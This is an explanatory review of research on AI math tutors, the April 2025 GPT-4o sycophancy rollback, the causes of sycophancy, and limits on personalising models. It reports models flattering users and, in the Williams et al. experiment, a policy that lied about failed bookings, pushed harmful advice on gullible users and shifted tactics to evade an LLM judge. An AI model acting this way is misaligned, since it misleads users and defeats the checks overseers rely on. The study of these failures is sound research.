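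To grade a tutor, the reward model scores the tutor's next reply against the one a human teacher gave at the same point. The tutor's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which its reply scores higher. On dialogues from the MathDial dataset, training raised the win rate of EDUARDO's 4-billion-parameter model from 30% to 78%, and that of its largest model from 82% to 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's win rate was 75%.

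EDUARDO's 89% win rate means that its next reply usually looks more like the guiding replies that the reward model learned to prefer, not that it teaches better than 89% of teachers. The human teachers in MathDial were also talking to simulated students. On dialogues from Eedi's platform, where the students were real, training raised the win rates of the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models but lowered the largest model's from 84% to 82%.

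The reward model also has no direct information about learning. In the TutorRL study, a version of LearnLM got this reward model's highest average score, 6.8, but the simulated student's solve rate rose by only 4.3 points. The TutorRL version with no weight on pedagogy scored −2.8, and the student's solve rate rose by 36.2 points. Much of that rise came from giving away answers, so it isn't evidence of better teaching. But a tutor can score well by asking good questions that still leave the student unable to solve the problem.

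MathTutorBench's reward model also judges whole lessons poorly. In the *PEARL* study, two experienced teachers compared 300 pairs of complete dialogues. The reward model matched their choices on 50.7% of pairs, no better than guessing, while PEARL's judge matched them on 82.0%. The reward model was trained on single replies, so this task was harder than the one it was built for. Still, a tutor that asks a good question at every turn can produce a poor lesson if it never lets the student finish.

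In the MathTutorBench paper, Macina and colleagues recommend using their tests to choose which models to study further, but say the tests cannot replace studies of learning. They also warn that tutors could exploit the reward model. TutorRL and EDUARDO used the reward model only for testing, so their scores on it are more believable. But the evidence is not entirely independent, because the same research group built the reward model and both tutors, and presumably has consistent views on good teaching.

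### How far a simulated student resembles a pupil

The student's parameters never change in TutorRL or EDUARDO. It does better after a dialogue only because its context then contains useful text, so it does not learn in the ordinary sense and cannot show whether a lesson would last until the following week. EDUARDO's instructions also told the student that it would be tested and should cooperate with the teacher.

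The EDUARDO team had a good reason to choose a fairly weak model as the student and give it no character to play. Many simulated students are capable models pretending to be confused, and they may recover as soon as the tutor says anything sensible. A weak model makes real mistakes, so the tutor has to find out what is wrong. But a tutor that learns to correct a language model's mistakes may be less good at correcting a 13-year-old's.

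*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a realistic simulator must limit what the student knows at each moment and reproduce the misconceptions behind the student's errors, whereas developers normally train language models to be as correct as possible. According to *StudentSim* (2026), earlier studies found that simulated students differed from real ones in how often they solved problems and what errors they made. Instructors also found the simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. *StudentSim* instead trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on other records from the same learner.

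Even detailed information about a pupil may not be enough to simulate them realistically. In TutorMoments, the model playing the student could read the full transcript of the real session, including what the pupil did next, but Zhang and colleagues still found that it learned unnaturally well. PEARL's simulator produced more convincing single replies. Experts shown a real and a simulated reply to the same tutor identified the real one 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But PEARL's simulated students showed frustration or lost interest in only 2.9% of their turns.

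Changing the simulated student between training and testing showed that PEARL and EDUARDO had learned more than the quirks of one model. PEARL's average score rose by 11.0 and 14.9 points with two simulators it had not trained with, and EDUARDO did well on TutorMoments with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the student. These tests cannot rule out weaknesses that simulated students share, such as endless patience. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, warns that an unrealistic simulator can distort both a tutor's training and its evaluation. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compares simulated replies with those of real students in 2,000 tutoring dialogues, and argues that developers cannot know whether a system is reliable until they have checked its simulated students against real ones.

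LLM judges raise a similar problem. EDUARDO used a Qwen model to judge dialogues in training and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge them in testing, so the tutor could not succeed by satisfying only one judge's criteria. But if both models overrate the same style of questioning, the error would not show up in testing. A reliable judge is more important here because neither EDUARDO nor PEARL used the KL penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting model.

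None of the three teams tested its tutor with human learners, and all three worked only on mathematics, where a program can easily check the student's final answer. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, pupils answered the first question of the next unit without help, which is the closest human equivalent of EDUARDO's test. A similar trial could give some pupils EDUARDO and others its untrained base model with the same prompt, then test both groups without a tutor a week later.

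## The GPT-4o rollback and the causes of excessive agreement

A developer can test a tutor's simulated student after every dialogue, but most conversations with a general chatbot have no such test. Users will, however, rate the answers for free. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was so sycophantic (ready to flatter and agree) that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

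OpenAI had made several changes at once and suspected that the combination had caused the problem. Other studies have examined the suspected causes separately. Some lie in the reward, and others in user information that a system adds to the prompt.

### What happened in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

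OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explaining that the model had also encouraged users' doubts and anger and urged some of them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update changed how training used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the new reward based on users' ratings probably made matters worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

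The arithmetic is the same as in Fine-Grained RLHF. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward from users' ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The candid answer leads by 0.2 if the ratings have a weight of 0.4, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if the weight is 0.6. OpenAI did not disclose its weights or report a test that removed one change at a time, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memory had worsened the sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

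Before launch, the update scored satisfactorily on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although their concerns were mainly about tone and style. None of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn.

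OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than immediate reactions, but it still measures what people like.

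### Training on users' approval

Researchers had already warned about this kind of reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so suits thumbs-up data better than a method that needs preference pairs. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second language model rated the conversations as those users might, and the researchers trained the first model on the rated conversations.

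The main policy was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had already had safety training. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. The policy learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement, and to endorse even extreme views when they asked about politics. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

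In these runs, every simulated user would reward a harmful answer, which is unrealistic for conversations like therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while those of the other 98% implied independence. The trained policy encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice. It also learned to target the 2% when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

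This is a form of personalisation, since the policy earned the most reward by treating the two groups differently. Ordinary RLHF partly protects against it. The policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When users supply the ratings, their messages contain clues about what they will reward.

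Existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Scores often barely moved even when all users rewarded harmful answers, and when only 2% did, they were no different from the original model's. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have seen an improvement.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data to the training mix, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, however, the policy stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging users from making them, a tactic the judge was less likely to detect.

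The experiment shows what training on bad feedback can do, but not how common such feedback is, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers. In the follow-up to PRISM by Kirk and colleagues, training on real people's ratings made models somewhat more sycophantic, but the study found nothing like encouraging drug use.

### How training amplifies a bias

A modest bias in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses prompts in which the user has stated or implied something false. It divides the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. The trained model will agree more often than the starting model did if the agreeing answers tend to score higher, and less often if the others do.

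Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, the best policy agrees 40% of the time. If β is 0.5, it agrees 65% of the time. The same reward adds much less agreement when the starting model almost always corrects the claim. If it starts by agreeing 0.1% of the time, a β of 1 raises this to only 0.3%.

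The bias comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its direction depends on the average log-odds of these choices, which can favour a different side than a simple count of wins. For example, an agreeing answer might be compared with ten equally likely corrections, nine clumsy and one excellent. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to each clumsy correction 60% of the time, but to the excellent one only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the corrections have a slightly higher average score, so light training would make agreement less common. A few very good corrections in the data can therefore offset a widespread but mild preference for agreement.

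Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Raising N in best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, where the correcting answers scored higher on average.

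They propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would cancel the agreeing answers' advantage and keep the rate at 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing while changing the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible. But it doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to know when the user is wrong, and the paper doesn't test it in training.

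They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt rates the answers, because someone with a false belief may prefer an answer that shares it. This is untested. If it is true, independent raters would be safer than users, but a personalised reward model needs the user's own choices.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study at Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), counts agreement as excessive only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Otherwise, its test would penalise a model for confirming that the Earth orbits the Sun.

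The grader is an LLM judge. It first uses information about the user's claim, including one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then sorts the reply into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. If the reply fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging, the grader records inappropriate agreement. A separate score from 0 to 6 measures how agreeable the reply is, whether or not the user is right.

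The method can detect implicit agreement. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. A reply that mentions various theories and says the science is still debated counts as sycophantic, because it treats a settled question as open. A good reply explains that scientists have rejected the link.

The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 replies. The proportion of replies marked as inappropriate agreement depended on which language model acted as the grader, ranging from 31% to 42% on one large set. Comparisons between conditions that use the same grader are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

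### A weak and uneven signal in preference data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this grader to test whether people's choices favour sycophantic replies in three datasets. HH-RLHF contains crowd workers' choices of the more helpful of two replies, Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, and Chatbot Arena contains visitors' votes. The gaps in the table are in percentage points. A positive gap means the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one or, in the last row, more often the only one with inappropriate agreement.

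| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
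| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

People preferred agreeable replies on average, but often because the user was right. The preferred replies were also less likely to wrongly contradict a user. When the grader counted only inappropriate agreement, the gap almost disappeared in Community Alignment and was about two points in the other datasets.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their conclusion is reasonable for the average, but the 23-point gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is large, and training could amplify it on those prompts. Because many of the claims are valid, a reward model might also learn to reward agreement in general. The team did not train models on the preference data, so it could not rule out either effect.

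The results do not conflict with those of Shapira and colleagues, who also found that the bias varied between prompts. But they are only indirect evidence about GPT-4o, because raters in all three datasets could compare a flattering reply with a more candid one, while a ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer.

### Rubrics that reward support

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models in their second experiment, using rubrics instead of people's choices. They started with 3,602 labels for values that other researchers had found in real conversations with an AI, and selected 20 that seemed likely to make an LLM judge reward sycophancy, including empathy, courtesy and supportiveness. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy.

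Some of the rubrics nevertheless defined the value as agreement. The supportiveness rubric had the judge reward replies that validate the user's views and penalise those that challenge them. The social harmony rubric favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

For each value, the team trained one copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases and those trained on the opposites in 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall difference was 1.07 points at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and it was still growing when training stopped.

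The 2.95-point difference overstates how much inappropriate agreement a developer would add by stressing such a value, because many of the opposite rubrics explicitly rewarded correction. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. The researchers had also chosen the values to produce an effect. With 20 randomly selected values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it involved one small model and does not show how often this happens in commercial training.

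The rubric's phrase about avoiding corrections is easy to find and delete, but a preference for agreement in thousands of human choices can be detected only through statistical analysis.

### Adding a user profile to the prompt

The third experiment in the Meta study changed the models' input but not their parameters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit sycophancy, each suited to one of 953 fictional users. They gave the messages to 14 models, with or without other text before them. The added text was a one-paragraph profile of the user, a 32,000-token conversation about the user's life, or a conversation of the same length about unrelated science, mathematics and coding.

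| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then the user's conversation | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then the unrelated conversation | +2.42 |
| Conversation containing personal material, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Unrelated conversation | −1.45 |

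The matching profile made all 14 models more sycophantic. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so the average increase of 6.97 is a poor guide to any particular model. The effect was almost the same whether the stakes were medium or high.

The user's attitude also affected how often the models agreed inappropriately. Without any profile, they did so with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who invited it.

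The 6.97 points probably overstate the effect of profiles in ordinary use, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge. The profiles were clearer and more consistent than real people are. Every message was also relevant to its profile, whereas a real memory system might retrieve a user's job and hobbies for a question about tax.

### Evidence from real users' conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used conversations between GPT 4.1 Mini and 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

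The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a model extracted from that history. Increases are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Increase with conversation history | Increase with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
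| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversation it came from. In the Meta study, a matching profile also had more effect than conversation alone. The 25-point figure for Llama 4 Scout is less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories, and the researchers had to leave those out.

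The two studies found opposite effects of irrelevant text on sycophancy. In the Meta study, an unrelated technical conversation slightly reduced it. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations raised it by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The tasks may explain the difference, since a long series of mathematics and science questions might make a model respond more analytically, while the unrelated conversations in Jain and colleagues' study included writing tasks. The two studies also used mostly different models.

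The findings on profiles are also inconsistent. Another user's profile had little effect in the Meta study, yet the students' profiles had large effects on conflicts unrelated to them. One likely reason is that Jain and colleagues' prompt told the models to personalise their answers. They suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. This is supported by their finding that how well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it sided with the student.

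How well a model understood the user did matter for political topics. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain possible government policies, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Conversation history alone had no significant effect, but the more accurately a model could infer a student's politics, the closer its explanations came to the student's views. Unlike siding with a user in a quarrel, echoing their politics requires knowledge of the user.

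### Adviser or debating partner

A profile can also make a model more willing to challenge its user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of fictional users, with no instruction on how to use them. An LLM judge then compared each personalised answer with one written without a description. If the description made no difference, the personalised answer would show more of any given quality in 50% of comparisons.

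When users asked for personal advice, the personalised answer was the more emotionally validating one 66% of the time, but the more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time. The models used information about the user to offer a different diagnosis. On conflicts from the Reddit forum Jain and colleagues used, personalised answers were again more validating but no more or less likely to blame the user.

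In debates, the descriptions had the less welcome effect of making the model more open to the user's opinion. The model first defended a position, the user then agreed or disagreed, and the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. In tests with one model, a few demographic details were enough to produce this effect, but neutral text with no personal relevance did not produce it.

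Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of a model. Describing the opponent to the defender did not significantly increase how often the defender abandoned its position. The defender did so more often when the opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience. This increase is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because personal experience can be a good reason to change one's mind.

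Kelley and Riedl found that personalisation did not change how often models blamed the user. This seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, but the instruction to personalise may explain the difference. Neither study tested the instruction separately from the profile, and doing so would be cheap and useful. Kelley and Riedl's distinction between tone and content also shows why a single sycophancy score can mislead. A reply can be both kinder to users and more critical of their assumptions, and a judge who looks only for validation would rate it as worse.

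### Training for warmth

Keeping tone and content separate is harder in training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make their tone warmer without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on factual and medical questions.

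The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The difference rose to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, even without suggesting a wrong answer. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

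Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which makes warmth the likely cause. Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

This experiment used no reward model or human ratings, so sycophancy can increase even when nobody rewards it, perhaps because warmth and agreement tend to occur together in training text. That complicates OpenAI's explanation, because the April update was also meant to improve ChatGPT's personality. It also complicates OpenAI's remedy of letting users choose a personality, because some who choose a friendlier one may get less accurate answers without knowing it. The friendly policy in Personalized Soups could also be less accurate, but Jang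 and colleagues did not measure this.

### Different remedies for rewards and profiles

Sycophancy that comes from training is stored in the model's parameters. It can appear in a new conversation with a user the model knows nothing about, and deleting a user's profile won't remove it. The developer has to retrain the model or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend preventing it by checking preference data for the kinds of claims on which raters favour unwarranted agreement, and giving those examples less weight. Explicit reward weights, such as those of Gaebler and colleagues, allow a similar check.

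The remedy can be simpler for a system that uses a profile, because it can leave the profile out of the prompt when a question calls for a factual answer or an honest judgement of the user's conduct. Jain and colleagues also suggest showing users which stored details influenced an answer and letting them limit personalisation. The system could also compare its answer with one written without the profile, though it would have to generate both. Removing only the user's opinions from the profile might not be enough, because a few demographic details affected the debates in Kelley and Riedl's study.

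The two causes interact, because training determines how a model responds to a profile. The small or insignificant effects for Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1 suggest that a model can use a profile without becoming noticeably more sycophantic. A prompt can also partly offset a fault in training, as OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt did.

A developer can separate the effects of training and memory by asking the old and new versions of a model the same questions, with and without user profiles. If the new version is more sycophantic even without a profile, training caused the change. If it is more sycophantic only with a profile, training has changed how the model uses personal information. OpenAI reported no such comparison for GPT-4o, so it remains unclear how much memory contributed.

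Personalised reward models make this test more important, because the user's identity affects the reward during training as well as the prompt afterwards. A policy could learn which users reward agreement, as one did with the 2% of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Testing the policy without profiles might miss the problem, and averaging over all users would hide it. The developer would need to test the policy with profiles of people likely to reward flattery and report those results separately.

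## Proposals for limits on personalisation

Testing a model with different user profiles can reveal that it flatters certain people, but somebody still has to decide how far those people may change it. The fullest proposal comes from Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, who published it in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) and revised it in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024). They list how personalised language models could benefit or harm people, then divide control between the law, companies and users.

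| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | Faster results, more useful answers, respect for the user's values, more control, a sense of empathy and companionship | Effort of giving feedback, dependency, reinforced biases, profiling, treating the model as human, loss of privacy |
| For society | Better access for marginalised groups, representation of more worldviews, wider participation in shaping AI, higher productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, job losses, environmental costs |

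Many of the risks come from the same features as the benefits. People may come to depend on a model because it is useful, and may tell it private things because it seems to understand them. Kirk and colleagues did not rank the risks by likelihood or severity. They relied heavily on research into social media and recommender systems, because little research on personalised language models existed at the time.

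### Three tiers of control

In the 2023 version, Tier One covers content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, written child sexual abuse material and threats of violence. The model's supplier must block this for everyone. Tier Two contains rules that the supplier, or another company building a product on the model, chooses. For example, it might require the model to present several views on contentious topics. Tier Three contains the user's preferences. A lower tier can never override a higher one.

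In a tutoring service, for example, the law could forbid some content, the company could forbid the tutor to reveal answers, and the pupil could ask for a friendlier tone or shorter hints within those limits. LearnLM's system instructions already give teachers this kind of authority over pupils' requests.

The 2024 version keeps the three levels and allows companies to set different limits. One company might let users tune a model towards far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled which principles should decide what belongs in each level. They also point out that the rules are hard to enforce because anyone with enough skill and computing power can build a personalised system on an openly released model.

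The tiers also offer little protection against legal content that is bad for the user. It is legal for a model to praise a poor business plan, and a company that profits from engagement has little reason to forbid it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) addresses this by sorting behaviour according to its effects. It proposes that style, tone, length and technical level can vary freely, that value-laden topics and vulnerable users call for safeguards, and that factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others must stay the same for everyone.

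This is a better rule in principle, but style and accuracy are hard to separate. The shorter answers in the Fine-Grained RLHF experiment contained more errors, and so did the answers of models trained to be warm. A developer who lets users adjust style has to check that doing so does not change accuracy.

Some users may need stricter limits than others. According to *SafeCRS* (2026), existing methods apply one definition of safety to everyone, although whether a horror film is a suitable recommendation depends on the viewer's age or history of trauma. The tiers can accommodate stricter limits for particular users, since tightening a limit does not override it.

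### How much control users should have

The best argument for giving users wide control is that a shared model already reflects particular people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", and note that about 20 workers supplied 80% of one influential set of preference data. If a developer refuses to personalise, those workers and the people who wrote their instructions still decide how the model behaves. An adult who wants blunt answers, or political arguments from their own tradition, usually harms nobody by getting them. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, others then have no grounds to interfere. Gârbacea adds that a shared model serves some people badly in several ways at once, because their tastes in formality, detail and style all differ from the majority's.

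The case for narrow control is that users' choices can hurt other people or the users themselves. Somebody could tune a model to write thousands of misogynistic comments. A person in a crisis might reward a model for encouraging a dangerous plan, and may be the least able to see the problem. One shared model is also much easier to audit than millions of personal versions. Gârbacea replies that every version can share the same core rules, which is a good answer if training enforces them.

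Supporters and critics of personalisation can both accept letting users choose the tone and length of responses, and firm rules against serious harm to others. They disagree mainly about politics, religion and emotional support, where following a user's sincere preferences may leave them worse informed or more isolated.

### Building a limit into training

The simplest way to limit a personal reward is to subtract a penalty for harm from it. Suppose a user asks for a quick way to lose weight. Answer A recommends a dangerous crash diet and Answer B a slower, safe one. The user's personal reward model scores A at 5 and B at 2. A cost model, which is shared by all users, scores the harm of A at 1 and of B at 0.

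| Rule | Answer A (dangerous) | Answer B (safe) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 5 | 2 | A |
| Subtract 2 × cost | 3 | 2 | A |
| Subtract 4 × cost | 1 | 2 | B |
| Subtract 4 × cost, for a user who scores A at 8 | 4 | 2 | A |
| Allow only answers with a cost below 0.5 | Excluded | 2 | B |

A penalty with a small weight lowers the reward for a dangerous answer, but a strong enough user preference still outweighs it. A constraint rules out the dangerous answer however much the user likes it.

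*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) warns that a developer who adds a shared safety reward to a new reward must tune the weight carefully, especially when the two rewards use different scales. Personal rewards make this harder because, as Poddar and colleagues pointed out, their scale can vary between users. If scores fall between 0 and 1, as theirs do, any weight above 1 would rule out Answer A. But if the two costs differed by only 0.1, the weight would have to exceed 10.

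*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a constraint instead. Training maximises the average reward for helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold, d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the objective as:

average of [reward − λ × (cost − d)]

Here λ is also a weight on safety, but the algorithm adjusts it during training, raising it while the average cost is above d. If we ignore the KL penalty, the first user in the example would get the safe answer only once λ passed 3, and the second only once it passed 6.

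An average is a rather weak limit. If d is 0.1, the policy can recommend the crash diet one time in ten. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes this "expected" constraint from a requirement that each answer be safe. The difference matters more for personalised models, because if the average covers all users, a threshold of 0.02 would let a policy always give dangerous advice to 2% of them, much as a policy did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A developer could apply the constraint to each user separately, but rare harms are hard to measure in one person's conversations.

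*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes an algorithm that trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the safety constraint, then tests whether the result is safe enough. The paper proves that the chance of accepting an unsafe model stays below a level chosen in advance, but this guarantee covers only harms that the cost model detects.

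A separate filter can check each answer before the user sees it. *One Adapts to Any* suggests either a shared safety model of this kind or a safety constraint during training, though its own method includes neither. In best-of-N, the system could discard unsafe candidates first, then use the personal reward to choose among the rest. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a related method for balancing reward against safety while the model writes, without changing its parameters.

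Filters also make mistakes. If personalised training makes a policy write ten times as many unsafe answers, a filter that misses 1% of them will let through ten times as many. This worry is reasonable because Dong and colleagues measured lower safety scores in reward models after further training on users' choices. A developer would do well to use both a constraint in training and a filter afterwards.

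### What a user's choices reveal

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so five choices can divide people into no more than 32 groups. In principle, 33 choices could single out one person among eight billion, although real choices are inconsistent and reveal much less. The subject of the choices matters more than their number, because one choice between answers about pregnancy or debt can reveal something that a hundred choices about tone would not.

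Gârbacea cites earlier research for the claim that systems can infer political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences, but does not measure how much a few choices reveal. Reward factorisation stores only a few weights per user, which probably reveal less than a full conversation history would but could still be correlated with sensitive traits.

Deleting a user's data is also hard. A company can quickly erase a user's profile or weights, but their choices may also have helped to train the base functions that all users share. Kirk and colleagues ask how users could exercise their right to be forgotten under European data protection law when a model has learned from them. Companies also have a reason to keep records of who made each choice, because reward factorisation depends on those records.

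### Needless personal details and narrower advice

Two studies in 2026 measured what happens when a model has personal information that it doesn't need. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRISK, a test with 3,000 manually checked questions and scenarios. The 13 models tested received a profile of ten attributes (such as age, health and economic status), extracts from simulated past conversations, or both. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged across the models, where higher is better.

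| | No personal information | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids needless personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Mentions options useful to the user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resists sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Wang and colleagues report average "degradation" of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, measured as the drop in percentage points from the first column to the last.

Models differed greatly in how often they brought up unnecessary details. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose to 91.0 when the researchers had it first consider whether it needed the personal information, so this fault seems fairly easy to correct.

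Narrower advice was harder to fix. To measure it, the team combined 50 user descriptions with 100 requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the models' suggestions into a list of about 20 options and marked which would be useful to each user. Asking five models to reflect before answering raised the share of useful options they mentioned by only 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points.

The harm may be smaller than the fall from 81 to 40 suggests, because a personalised answer can reasonably discuss a few options in depth instead of listing sixteen. But the options left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, which suggests the models relied partly on stereotypes. Users might not notice, since they never see the missing options.

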